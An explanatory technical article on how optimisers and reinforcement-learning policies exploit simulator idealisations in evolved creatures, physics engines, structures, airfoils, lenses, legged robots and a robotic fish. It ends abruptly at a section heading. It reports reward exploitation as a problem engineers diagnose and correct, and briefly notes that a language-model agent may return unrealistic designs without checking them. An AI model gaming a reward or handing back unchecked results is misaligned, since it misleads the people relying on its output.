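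Feldt's 1998 paper warns that the simulator must be free of errors because it is a single point of failure for every program developed in it. The simulator still idealised the system by leaving out the inertia of the hydraulics and the oscillation caused by the stretch of the tape. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, reports that none of 400 evolved programs overloaded the cable, and suggests that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. Relying on this simulator alone for that conclusion would be risky, because oscillation in a stretching tape could raise the peak load.

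### Falling is real physics

Sims's tall creatures scored well on ground speed by toppling over, without exploiting a numerical error. A body whose centre of mass drops by one metre can reach about 4.4 m/s, in a simulator or in reality. The energy came from the creature's starting position, and the engine calculated it correctly. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle to the ground before he measured its speed.

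The difference shows up in an energy account. Over any run in still surroundings, a body's total energy, including the energy of its height, can rise by no more than the work its motors have done:

E_end − E_start ≤ W_motors

A falling tower satisfies this condition, but a swimmer that twitches to exploit integration errors does not. The condition fails to catch cases like Feldt's overflow, in which a program benefits from a force that the simulator reports wrongly, even though no body gains energy.

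Two more examples pass the energy test but still did not do what the experimenters intended, and a more accurate engine would have changed neither result. Peter Krcah rewarded creatures for how high they lifted the block that had started lowest. Lehman and colleagues report that some evolved into a long pole with heavy blocks on top, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and somersaulted, scoring almost ten times better than before. In some of Taylor and Massey's runs, creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass and counted as travel.

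### How far to trust the anecdotes

Much of the evidence for these cases comes from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which has limits as a source. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors of the chosen anecdotes became co-authors. The people who ran the experiments tell the stories themselves, in some cases more than twenty years later. Nobody submitted searches in which nothing odd happened, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often optimisers exploit a physics engine.

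Details may also have changed in the retelling. Lehman and colleagues put Feldt's braking system on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's own papers from the 1990s put it on a runway. The Sims account has older support, since *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) mentions film of outtakes in which his creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. The main claim about time steps does not depend on anyone's memory, because the energy gain follows from the arithmetic of the method.

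### What remains in current engines

All these cases are history, and the engines that now train robots handle contact with more care. They start from an exact law for rigid bodies. If φ is the gap between two surfaces and λ the force pressing them apart, then

φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, φλ = 0

Under the first law of rigid contact, bodies never overlap, never pull on each other, and exert a force only when they touch. A second law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the normal force, λ. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that engine designers must choose between reproducing these laws exactly and softening them. Exact methods lead to nonconvex problems, which are difficult to solve reliably. Softened versions always have a single solution that the computer can find, but they introduce physical errors. In some of them, sliding objects lift off the surface,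 and objects in a robot's grip slowly slip.

One such error is the overlap between bodies in a softened contact. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the overlap at rest as the load divided by the contact's stiffness. With the 20,000 N/m spring from the earlier example, a 1 kg object at rest sinks by half a millimetre, and a finger pressing with 40 N sinks by 2 mm. A hand that squeezes harder therefore sinks deeper into the object, which could matter in tasks with thin or small parts.

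Some engines replace the round cone of permitted friction forces with a pyramid, because flat sides are easier to compute. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on learning to correct simulated collisions, notes that friction may then no longer line up with the direction of sliding. With a four-sided pyramid, resistance to sliding along a diagonal differs from resistance along an axis by a factor of up to √2, so an optimiser could gain by pushing an object in the easier direction. *Adaptive Manipulation Potential and Haptic Estimation for Tool-Mediated Interaction* (2026) says that softened contacts may also introduce internal forces or inconsistent energy behaviour.

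The literature makes it hard to tell which engine is least exposed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that only two of the engines it compared have papers that report an overlap depth, and that the published figures are not comparable. No engine's paper states a default time step, although the surplus energy of a contact can depend on the square of that step. Overlap also depends on user settings. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a new engine, dropped arrays of cubes, spheres and other shapes about 5 cm across onto a flat box and recorded the overlaps for 1,000 steps. Raising one contact setting made the overlaps deeper, and raising another made them shallower. With suitable tuning, the new engine matched or beat MuJoCo Warp, a version of the widely used MuJoCo engine, so a ranking of the two depends partly on how users tune them.

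*Physical AI* warns that a policy can learn to exploit overlaps, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. The errors an optimiser can find depend on the time step, collision shapes, contact softness and solver precision. *CLASH* adds that modern simulators generally predict the motion after an impact well enough to be useful, and that real data can then correct the prediction.

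Physics engines also still make outright mistakes. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined the robot benchmark RoboTwin, which runs on the engine PhysX 5.3.1. When a robot had to place a can in a basket, the engine sometimes calculated that the can was deep inside the basket's wall, by a median of 21.5 mm across 99 incidents. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces involved were typically 15 mm apart at the start of the time step, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it. The engine then removed the nonexistent overlap within one step. If the step lasted 0.01 s, for example, this correction would mean a speed of about 2 m/s.

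The cause was a fixed threshold in the distance calculation. PhysX discarded a triangle as too small to use if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two of its sides in metres. That works out as an area of about 1.7 cm², and small pieces of a thin wall fall below it. With the far lower threshold of version 5.4.0, all 20 false contacts that the researchers recomputed disappeared, and four genuine ones kept their depth. In the simulator, the same change cut the episodes with such a fault from 18 to 1 for a scripted controller on the can task, and from 6 to 0 on a task of stacking bowls.

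The fault resembles the one that launched Sims's jumpers, but here it hindered the robot by knocking away objects that the robot had handled correctly. Nobody had optimised the scripted controller to use the false contacts. A reinforcement learning policy trained on the can task might learn to keep the can away from thin walls, while one rewarded for throwing the can might learn to move it towards them.

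## What goes wrong when structures, wings and lenses are optimised for ideal conditions?

Engineers who optimise structures, wings and lenses can often rely on better-tested equations than the contact models in physics engines. The law that describes how light bends at a glass surface, for example, is accurate enough for almost any lens. But a design can still fail in use if the simulator allows sizes that nobody could make, covers only one operating condition, or assumes that every part is made exactly as drawn.

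### Designs without limits

The lens more than 20 metres thick came from a search on a well-known contest problem. In 1990 the International Lens Design Conference asked participants to design a system of four spherical lenses with a focal length of 100 mm. The score was the size of the blur spot, the patch of light that forms where rays should meet at a point, averaged over three angles of incoming light. The 11 best entries fell into only two families, and the organisers concluded that these were probably the best possible designs. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reproduces the rules, which required the glass to be at least 2 mm thick but set "no upper limit on the size of the lens".

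The evolved system therefore broke no rule. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reports that its blur spot measured 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than the 0.00218 mm of the best human entry. The system was 23 metres long. Lehman and colleagues write that it outperformed the earlier designs by a factor of two, which these figures do not support. They may have confused it with another lens by Gagné's group, which was nominally almost twice as good as an expert's design.

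A ray tracer, the program that scores a lens, follows each ray from surface to surface and bends it according to

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials and θ₁ and θ₂ are the ray's angles to a line perpendicular to the surface. Between surfaces the ray travels in a straight line, and a longer path costs nothing. The contest score ignored the weight of the glass, the light it absorbs, and the difficulty of casting 20 metres of it without flaws.

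The human experts also used this freedom. According to the dimensions Beaulieu and colleagues list, the winning entry contains a lens about 218 mm thick, more than twice the system's focal length.

Limiting the size of the design seems to have made the results little or no worse. Beaulieu and colleagues had earlier capped the thickness of each lens, and each gap between lenses, at 250 mm. Their search reached a blur spot of 0.0019 mm, compared with 0.0024 mm for the best human entry by the same measure, a reported improvement of 23%. A second search refined this design to 0.0016 mm, a reported improvement of 34%. The thickest lens in the refined design was 174 mm, thinner than the thickest in the best human entry. The two studies used different algorithms and measured the human entry slightly differently, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the extra 22 metres brought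 no visible benefit, and the later search probably drifted to that size because the score did not penalise it.

The search that put every carbon atom at one point also reached a region that nobody had thought to exclude. Lehman and colleagues call the physicists' energy model "well-vetted", but the vetting presumably covered the distances at which real atoms sit. Suppose that the model adds up an energy for each pair of atoms. In a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms, each atom bonds to three neighbours, which makes 90 bonds. If all 60 atoms sit at one point, there are

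60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770

pairs at distance zero. The pile then has the lower energy if the model assigns each of these pairs more than about a twentieth of the binding energy of a real bond. A modest error at a distance that never occurs in nature would be enough.

Lehman and colleagues describe a third case, in which Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary search to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The resulting layouts scored very well on a criterion that geologists normally use, but an expert rejected them as chaotic piles of angular rocks. Human interpreters would never have proposed such layouts, so geologists had never needed a criterion that ruled them out.

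### Checkerboards in structural design

In topology optimisation, a computer decides where to put material in a structure. The engineer specifies the available space, the loads, and the amount of material, and divides the space into small elements, usually squares in two dimensions. The optimiser gives each element i a density ρᵢ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It tries to minimise the compliance f, which is low when the structure is stiff:

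f(ρ) = Fᵀ K(ρ)⁻¹ F, subject to Σ ρᵢ vᵢ ≤ V*

F lists the loads, K is the stiffness matrix of the whole structure, vᵢ is the volume of element i, and V* is the total volume of material allowed. Most manufacturers cannot make material of half density, so a common method discourages it by making an element's stiffness proportional to ρᵖ. With p = 3, a half-density element has only an eighth of the stiffness of a solid one.

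The resulting designs often contained areas where solid and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard. Díaz and Sigmund showed in 1995 that the finite-element model, which calculates how the structure deforms, greatly overestimates the stiffness of this pattern. Engineers had at first believed that it was some sort of optimal microstructure, according to *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998).

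The error comes from the way the model describes each square. The simplest kind of element calculates movement only at the four corners and interpolates between them. Two solid squares that touch at a corner share that corner, so the model treats them as firmly joined. Now stretch a large checkerboard evenly, so that every corner moves in proportion to its position. At each corner, two solid squares lie diagonally opposite each other and pull with equal and opposite forces, as do the two empty ones. The forces balance, so this even stretch is the model's solution, and the stiffness of the checkerboard is simply the average:

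E_model = ½ (E_solid + E_empty)

If the empty squares have no stiffness, the simulated checkerboard is half as stiff as a solid block and uses half the material. No real arrangement of that much material can be stiffer in any direction. Parallel bars can match it only along their length, while the checkerboard has this stiffness in every direction. It is four times as stiff as a uniform layer of half-density material with p = 3.

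A real checkerboard could carry almost no load because its squares meet only at points. The four-node model also overestimates how well a checkerboard conducts heat. If the two materials have different conductivities k₁ and k₂, the exact effective conductivity is √(k₁k₂), which is zero if one of them does not conduct. The model again gives the average of the two.

The usual remedy is a filter. *STORX* (2026), which presents an open-source program for topology optimisation, still needs one because its elements also overrate checkerboards. Its filter replaces the density of each element with a weighted average over the elements around it. As a simple version, take the plain average over a square and its eight neighbours. Each solid square in a checkerboard then has a density of 5/9 and each empty square 4/9. With p = 3, the model now gives the pattern a stiffness of

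½ [ (5/9)³ + (4/9)³ ] ≈ 0.13

relative to solid material, instead of 0.5. That is almost the same as for the even layer, at 0.125, so the checkerboard loses its advantage.

Sigmund's 1994 filter instead averages the estimated effect on the score of adding material to each element. Sigmund and Petersson describe it as very efficient at removing checkerboards but acknowledge that it rests on a rule of thumb. With such methods, it may be unclear which mathematical problem the final design solves. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) supports the density filter by proving that, with suitable restrictions of this kind, checkerboards cannot persist as the elements get smaller.

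Elements with eight or nine nodes describe the deformation better, but they take much more computing time and do not always prevent checkerboards. In one example that Sigmund and Petersson cite, they do so only if p is below 2.29. Some commercial programs smooth the picture of the finished design. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it leaves the underlying error in place.

Smaller elements can also lead to a different problem, even when the stiffness calculation is right. Replacing some of a structure's holes with more numerous, smaller ones generally makes it stiffer for the same amount of material. The ideal design therefore has infinitely fine holes, which no finite design can match. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam designed by computer with 600 elements and again with 5,400, and the second design has many more thin members. A filter with a fixed radius prevents this by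 setting a minimum width for each member. The filter also blurs the members' edges and lowers the calculated stiffness somewhat, because it excludes the finest designs.

### Wings for a single flight condition

A simulator can calculate every case correctly and still lead to a poor design if the score covers too few cases. Drela (1998) showed this in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* with an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. He started with the DAE-11, which he had designed in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus, and used an optimiser to reduce its drag at a single lift coefficient. The lift coefficient measures lift relative to the wing's area, the air's density and the square of the speed, so an aircraft of fixed weight needs a higher one when it flies more slowly.

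Without limits on shape, the optimiser made the airfoil too thin to build. After several attempts, Drela settled on fixed thicknesses at two points, fixed angles at the front and rear edges, and a limit on the airfoil's tendency to pitch. With 40 free parameters, the optimiser then reduced the drag coefficient by 16%, from 0.00994 to 0.00836. The paper gives the reduction as 13% and prints both coefficients ten times too large.

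The improvement came from a small bump. At the low speeds of such an aircraft, the smooth flow near the surface separates from the wing, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. The pocket of slow air underneath, called a separation bubble, causes drag. The optimiser placed the bump where it filled this pocket, but the pocket moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the flow separates from the bump itself and forms a larger pocket than before. At higher lift, the flow becomes turbulent too early, which increases friction and soon leads to a stall. As Drela gave the optimiser more free parameters, the range of lift over which the new airfoil was better shrank almost to nothing.

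He next scored the airfoil at two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5, and the optimiser produced two bumps. Drag was low at both values but higher between them, and he judged this airfoil inferior to the original too. With six lift coefficients between 0.8 and 1.6, the optimiser produced six bumps. The losses between the sampled points were much smaller, and the airfoil was slightly better than the original over the lower part of the range.

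Drela concludes that the number of operating conditions in the score should grow in proportion to the number of design parameters. A simple estimate shows why. Let R be the range of lift coefficients in use, and w the range over which one bump helps. The score needs about

n ≈ R/w

conditions to leave no unsampled gaps. With K parameters, the smallest bump that the optimiser can make is about 1/K of the airfoil's length, so w shrinks roughly as 1/K and n grows in proportion to K. Each step of the search then requires n flow calculations. The number of steps also grows with K, so doubling the number of parameters roughly quadruples the computing time.

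Airliner wings, which fly close to the speed of sound, have a similar problem with shock waves. Drela optimised another airfoil, the RAE 2822, at Mach 0.74 and cut its calculated drag coefficient by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. The new shape had a slight bump that removed the shock at that speed, but it had considerably more drag than the original at lower Mach numbers. Drela also optimised the airfoil across four Mach numbers, from 0.68 to 0.76, and called the result an attractive improvement, although the surface still had a small bump for each of them.

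This second example was harder because the problem statement lacked some necessary limits. Drela first fixed the thickness at only one point, and the optimiser thinned the wing on either side, where an airliner needs room for its main structural beam. He replaced the rule with one based on how far the beam would stretch under load. The optimiser then kept a reasonable thickness but hollowed out the underside in front of the beam, which might also be impractical. Drela says that such shortcomings were not apparent at the outset, so an engineer using optimisation still works by trial and error, but revises the problem statement instead of the shape.

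Optimising a shape for several conditions usually sacrifices some performance at the original one, because the best shape for that condition alone has the lowest possible drag there. A master's thesis at Purdue University, *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, treated flight speed as uncertain and scored each airfoil over randomly drawn speeds. The resulting airfoil was no better than a conventional design at the intended condition but had at least 32% less drag at others.

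Like the car on the flat road, Drela's airfoils were optimised for too narrow a range of conditions, but he could find the weakness just by running his flow program at lift coefficients and speeds that the score had left out. Recalculating a checkerboard under a different load with the same four-node elements, however, would repeat the error.

### Perfect copies and buckling

Most simulators score a design exactly as drawn, but factories make copies that differ slightly from it. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) measured how much this matters for a practical camera lens with five elements. Optical designers had spent about 40 hours on their version, and an evolutionary search produced another with a blur spot about half as large.

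Thibault and colleagues then simulated 20 imperfect copies of each design. They varied each lens's thickness and position by up to about 0.1 mm, and also varied the tilt of its surfaces and the properties of the glass.

| | Experts' lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the blur spot | 300% | 850% |
| Worst growth among 20 copies | 500% | 1,900% |
| Blur that 50% of copies would stay below | 25 µm | 34 µm |
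| Blur that 90% of copies would stay below | 32 µm | 63 µm |

*Simulated effect of manufacturing errors, from Thibault and colleagues.*

If the experts' blur spot starts at 1 unit, it grows to 4 on average. The evolved one starts at about 0.5 but grows to 4.75, so it ends up larger. Errors in the thickness of a single lens caused much of this growth and could by themselves enlarge the spot by 1,500%. The difference in sensitivity is large, although twenty copies give only a rough idea of the extremes and nobody built either lens for this comparison.

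The search did not penalise shapes that are sensitive to manufacturing errors because its score left those errors out. Thibault and colleagues suggest including them. Scoring 20 imperfect copies of every candidate would take about 20 times as many ray-tracing calculations, and the program would probably choose a lens with a larger nominal blur spot.

A related experiment by Gagné and colleagues illustrates this kind of trade-off. Their best lens for image quality alone concentrated 75% of the light within a circle 11.7 µm across. When the search also minimised an estimate of cost, one of the resulting designs needed a circle 15.0 µm across, 28% wider, to capture the same share of light.

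Small errors in shape can also matter greatly for structures that fail by buckling, a sudden sideways collapse under compression. Augusti's column, a textbook model, shows how optimisation can create this sensitivity. A rigid upright bar of length L stands on a hinge and carries a weight P. It can lean north–south or east–west, and two springs at its base, with stiffnesses k₁ and k₂, resist these movements. A perfectly upright bar stands until

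P = min(k₁, k₂) / L

An optimiser with a fixed total stiffness to divide between the springs will make them equally stiff, because otherwise the weaker direction would fail first.

The bar can now fall diagonally. Let k be the stiffness of each spring and r the sideways movement of the top, as a fraction of L. At the predicted failure load, leaning lowers the weight, which releases energy. The springs absorb energy as they turn:

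| | Energy for a small lean r |
|---|---|
| Released by the weight, in any direction | k (r²/2 + r⁴/8) |
| Absorbed by the springs, leaning north | k (r²/2 + r⁴/6) |
| Absorbed by the springs, leaning north-east | k (r²/2 + r⁴/12) |

If the bar leans north, the spring absorbs more energy than the weight releases, so the bar does not collapse. If it leans north-east, each spring turns through a smaller angle and together they absorb less energy than the weight releases, so the bar falls.

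If the bar already leans slightly to the north-east when it is built, it fails below the predicted load. For a small initial lean ε, also as a fraction of L, the highest load it can carry is approximately

P_max ≈ (k/L) [ 1 − ½ (3ε)^(2/3) ]

A lean of 1 mm per metre of height reduces the load by 1%, 10 mm by about 5%, and 30 mm by about 10%. The first millimetre reduces it more than any later one, so even a carefully built bar cannot carry the full load. Warner Koiter's 1945 theory of buckling gives the same two-thirds power for many structures. Thin shells can lose far more than this bar because they have many buckling patterns with nearly equal failure loads.

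An engineer can allow for such errors by modelling the bar with the largest lean an inspector would accept and optimising the load at which it collapses. For a lean of 30 mm per metre, the springs must be about 11% stiffer to carry the load the perfect bar was supposed to carry. A limit of 10 mm per metre reduces the extra stiffness to about 5% but requires more accurate construction.

### Designs by generative models and agents

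Engineers can also let a generative model propose shapes, or ask a language model to write the search program. Neither method changes what the simulator leaves out. A generative model trained on existing lenses would rarely propose one 20 metres thick, which gives some protection if engineers only choose the best of its proposals. If it produces such a lens once in a million designs, a batch of 1,000 proposals has only a 0.1% chance of including one.

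This protection weakens if engineers repeatedly retrain the model on its highest-scoring designs. Somewhat thicker lenses may score slightly better and become common, and the next round can build on them. If each round made the 20-metre lens ten times as likely, after three rounds a batch of 1,000 designs would have a 63% chance of including one.

A language-model agent that writes its own search program may start with less protection against unrealistic designs, because the program can try any dimensions the ray tracer accepts, regardless of which lenses appeared in the model's training data. The model may be able to identify a 20-metre lens as absurd, but that affects the result only if the agent writes a size limit into the program or checks the winning design before returning it.

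## What have robot controllers learned to exploit?

Unlike a lens, which keeps one shape throughout its test, a robot's policy picks a new action many times a second, so it can also steer the robot into situations where the simulator overestimates how well the robot would perform. Reported examples involve the ground, the motors, the surrounding water and the edges of the simulated world, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

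### Ground that is always flat

Suppose that a four-legged robot takes two steps a second with each leg, and that the part of the leg it lifts weighs 0.5 kg. Lifting every foot one centimetre higher then takes

8 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 0.01 ≈ 0.4 W

Reward functions for walking usually reward speed and penalise effort. Lifting the feet higher always takes more effort but helps only on uneven ground, so training on a perfectly flat simulated floor favours a gait in which the feet rise just high enough not to drag. On a real pavement, a robot with this gait trips over a pebble or the edge of a slab.

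Designers can pay for the lifting directly. *PGTT* (2025), which presents a method for walking over rough terrain, includes this term in its reward:

−0.5 Σ (z* − z)² |v|

Here z is the height of a foot, z* is the height it should have, v is its horizontal speed, and the sum runs over all the feet. The penalty is largest when a foot moves quickly at the wrong height. Another term adds each foot's time in the air minus half a second, which penalises short, shuffling steps.

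In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained simulated bodies on courses with hurdles, gaps, ramps and platforms, and generated a new course for every run. The reward was mostly forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque. It contained no term for lifting the feet, yet a simple two-legged walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as its body. Heess and colleagues argue that varied terrain widens the difference in reward between robust and fragile solutions. On a flat floor, a gait that skims the ground scores slightly higher than a high-stepping one, but on a course with hurdles it makes little progress.

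They also trained some policies for the walker and a four-legged body on flat ground and others on hurdles, then changed the friction, the strength of the motors or the slope of the ground, or added rubble. The policies received no information about these changes. Those trained on hurdles tended to cope better, and clearly so in some tests. Both the training and the tests took place in simulation, and the tests used representative policies from each kind of training.

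### What happens to flat-floor policies on real robots

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, ran a similar comparison on a real four-legged robot at a test site that imitates the surface of the Moon. They trained one policy on a flat floor with fixed settings, a second on a flat floor with varied friction and body measurements, and a third on slopes of up to 20 degrees. The three performed about equally well on flat ground.

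The researchers then had the robot walk across the side of an incline, ten times with each policy. With the fixed-settings policy, it fell nine times, within a couple of seconds of starting to climb. With the varied-friction policy, it fell in some trials and crossed in others. With the slope-trained policy, it either crossed or stopped halfway. Naik and colleagues think the policy may have learned in simulation to stop to avoid the penalty for falling.

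Training on a flat floor cannot fully explain the falls, because the varied-friction policy had not been trained on slopes either and fell less often. The experiment also does not show that a skimming gait caused the falls. The paper gives no foot heights, and a robot on the side of a slope can fall simply because its weight shifts downhill. Showing an exploit would require evidence that the policy's gait scored higher in training than a sturdier one, and only because the floor was flat.

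The team also tested the effect of training with fixed friction, using a wet vinyl sheet. The robot fell in three of ten trials with a policy trained at a single friction coefficient of 1.0, and did not fall with one trained on coefficients from 0.6 to 1.0. If the two policies were equally good, all three falls would occur with the fixed-friction policy by chance about one time in ten, so this result is only suggestive.

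*FORGE* (2026) describes a counterexample, a humanoid robot whose policy trained only on flat ground but which could run over uneven, sloping grass. On sand, it walked, hopped on one leg and went back to walking. The method first generates a reference motion from a simplified model of the robot, and the policy learns to follow it. If that reference specifies how the feet should swing, the policy has little freedom to save energy by skimming the feet over the ground, which could explain why training on a flat floor did so little harm. The paper presents these runs as demonstrations and gives no success rate.

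### Rough terrain and its own idealisations

The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) reports that legged robots now cross flat ground reliably and increasingly manage rough and broken terrain, but still lack the dexterity to place their feet carefully. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid covered 1.3 km of an industrial park in 40 minutes, including stairs, high platforms and grassy slopes, without a misstep or a reset. In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid completed six of ten attempts at a harder 50 m course, which had a 20-degree slope, two kinds of staircase, and stepping stones 25 cm long with 60 cm gaps between them. The failures came from its feet catching the edges of stones and stairs, and from the swing of a 2 kg load.

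*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) also found a problem with edges. It compared a humanoid policy trained to keep its feet away from stair edges with one trained without that constraint. Both climbed the simulated stairs every time. On real stairs, the edge-avoiding policy succeeded in ten of ten trials and the other in eight of ten, and a photograph shows the robot slipping after it stepped on an edge. If the policies were equally reliable, a result at least this favourable to the edge-avoiding one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Still, the simulated success rate showed no benefit from avoiding edges, even though the other policy placed less of each foot on the stair.

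*LoComposition* (2026) reports a larger reversal. It compares two policies for a four-legged robot, only one of which was trained to take energy use into account. The other policy reached harder terrain in simulation, but on the real robot it failed all five attempts at a course with a 10 cm step, a 20 cm step and a downward ramp. The energy-aware policy succeeded on the harder courses and, on flat ground, used half as much energy to cover the same distance.

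The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the less efficient gait had all four feet off the ground 22–26% of the time, which made it more sensitive to timing errors. The energy-aware gait always kept at least one foot down. An energy penalty encourages skimming on flat floors, but on rough terrain it can discourage leaps that work only with near-perfect timing, so it does not by itself make a gait fragile.

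Even rough simulated terrain is usually idealised in that it never collapses. Thousands of simulated robots can share a single piece of terrain as long as none of them alters it. If the ground collapsed under one robot, the hole would be there for all the others too. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2026) solves this by cutting an opening in the shared floor and holding each robot up with calculated forces. When the ground collapses under one robot, the program removes that robot's support and keeps supporting the others.

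A wheeled four-legged robot trained in this way learned to back out onto firm ground, and it did so on real hardware in four scenarios that Kadokawa and colleagues built. But the policy relies only on measurements of the robot's own joints and motion, and the team warns that it may mistake an ordinary step down for a collapse.

### Motors that never overheat

Foot lifting can have a second benefit that simulators leave out. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) trained a rough-terrain policy for a four-legged robot with a wheel at the end of each leg. Under this policy, the robot mostly rolled, and the real one could climb 24 cm steps. On long journeys, however, its legs gradually spread outwards and the hip motors overheated. The manufacturer's controller had the same problem and eventually triggered a thermal shutdown.

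Aljalbout and colleagues list heat among the physical effects that simulators often overlook. In a simulator that leaves it out, a motor can hold a heavy load all day without overheating. Matsuzawa and colleagues' training reward penalised torque, but not enough to keep the load off their robot's hips. They guessed that lifting each foot now and then would bring the legs back into position, so they trained a second policy, for flat ground, with an incentive to do this. The robot then travelled about 2.8 km, on a route that included pavements, a park and stairs, without having to stop because of heat.

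The robot switched back to the first policy for stairs and other rough ground. Whether the original rolling gait counts as an exploit is debatable, because rolling is also efficient on real ground and the missing heat mattered only on journeys far longer than a typical test.

### Water without a wake

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, studied a soft robotic fish at ETH Zurich. A single motor turns a pulley that pulls two tendons to bend a flexible plastic tail from side to side. The team wanted a policy that could make the fish swim to any target. Simulating the water's flow in detail would have been too slow for reinforcement learning, so they used a model in which the force on the fish depends only on its speed at that instant. The model has no wake, whereas a real fish gets much of its thrust from the vortices its tail sheds.

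For a tail that swings with amplitude A and frequency f, the model calculates

v = A · 2πf

thrust ∝ v²

where v is the speed of the tail. Only the product of amplitude and frequency matters. At a peak speed of 5 radians per second, for example, the tail could swing by 35° to each side at 1.3 Hz or by 4.6° at 10 Hz. The model gives the large, slow stroke and the small, fast flutter the same thrust.

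When a policy commanded the motor's angle directly, training settled on the flutter. Maloney and colleagues do not explain why training produced this rather than a slow stroke with equal thrust. The reward for their final policy included a small penalty for large actions. If the unconstrained policy was trained with a similar penalty on the commanded angle, the flutter would have been penalised slightly less than the slow stroke, which may explain the result.

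The researchers had fitted the model to recordings of the real fish swimming with strokes of 1 to 4 Hz. They divided the fish into three zones (head and body, tail, and fin) and gave each zone five coefficients. Some of the fin's coefficients were more than ten times as large as the head's because they had to account for the thrust from vortices, which the model left out. There is no particular reason to expect these coefficients to stay accurate at frequencies the researchers had not measured.

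### Why speed limits and filters failed

Limiting motor speed does not prevent the flutter, because the tail need not move faster in a flutter than in the slow stroke. A policy can reach any speed limit at a higher frequency by reducing the amplitude, so the limit caps the thrust but not the frequency.

Another option is a filter that smooths the commands and weakens rapid changes. With a simple first-order filter, a command of amplitude A and frequency f moves the tail at a speed of

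v = 2πfA / √[1 + (f/f_c)²]

where f_c is the frequency at which the filter takes full effect. As f rises, the filter shrinks the movement, but the tail makes more movements per second. The speed keeps rising towards 2πf_cA and never falls. If f_c is 4 Hz, going from 4 to 20 Hz still increases the speed by 39%. The filter makes the flutter less profitable but never makes a lower frequency better, and Maloney and colleagues found that it pushed the policy towards even higher frequencies.

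Their solution was a trajectory generator, a small program between the policy and the motor that can produce only smooth, repeating strokes. The policy sets six numbers: the frequency, the centre of the swing, and four coefficients a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ that determine its size and shape. The generator then calculates the motor angle as

θ = θ_c + a₁ cos φ + b₁ sin φ + a₂ cos 2φ + b₂ sin 2φ

where the phase φ advances at the chosen frequency, up to a cap. In training the cap was 4 Hz, the top of the measured range. To reach a peak speed of 5 radians per second under this cap, the tail has to swing by at least 11° if it follows a plain sine wave. The terms with 2φ repeat twice per stroke and could in principle reach 8 Hz, so the cap is not quite as strict as it looks.

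To see which policies stayed within the measured range, the team calculated how much of the power in the tail's velocity lay below 4 Hz.

| Motion | Share below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Real recordings used to fit the water model | 92% |
| Direct commands, simulated | 44% |
| Direct commands with a filter, simulated, swimming forwards | 93% |
| Direct commands with a filter, simulated, when the gait reversed | 68% |
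| Trajectory generator, simulated | 97% |
| Trajectory generator, real fish | 62% |

*From Maloney and colleagues.*

The generator worked less well in the pool than in the simulator. Part of the difference arose because the team had mistakenly set the frequency cap on the real fish to 6 Hz, which raised every frequency by half. Correcting for this brings the share to 77%. Irregular timing in the motor's angle readings makes the measured share a lower bound, but the paper does not fully explain the remaining difference.

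### The fish's motor

The simulator also idealised the motor. The team measured the real motor only after the pool tests and found that it differed greatly from the simulated one.

| | Simulated motor | Measured motor |
|---|---|---|
| Position gain (how hard it corrects an error in angle) | 800 | 5.41 |
| Rotor inertia, kg·m² | 0.001 | 0.0113 |
| Damping, N·m·s/rad | 0 | 0.48 |
| Delay, ms | 0 | about 14 |

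*From Maloney and colleagues.*

The tail resists bending with a stiffness k of about 0.98 N·m per radian. At rest, a motor with gain k_p reaches a fraction k_p/(k_p + k) of the commanded angle, which is 99.9% for the simulated motor and 85% for the real one. For a command that oscillates, the measured values suggest a fraction of

k_p / √[(k_p + k − Iω²)² + (bω)²]

where I is the rotor's inertia, b is the damping and ω = 2πf. This comes to about 80% at 1.3 Hz and 11% at 10 Hz, leaving out the water and the tail's own inertia. The delay also matters more at high frequencies, since 14 ms is 2% of a stroke at 1.3 Hz and 14% of one at 10 Hz. A policy that uses slow strokes can therefore tolerate a poor model of the motor, while one that flutters depends on it.

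### In the pool

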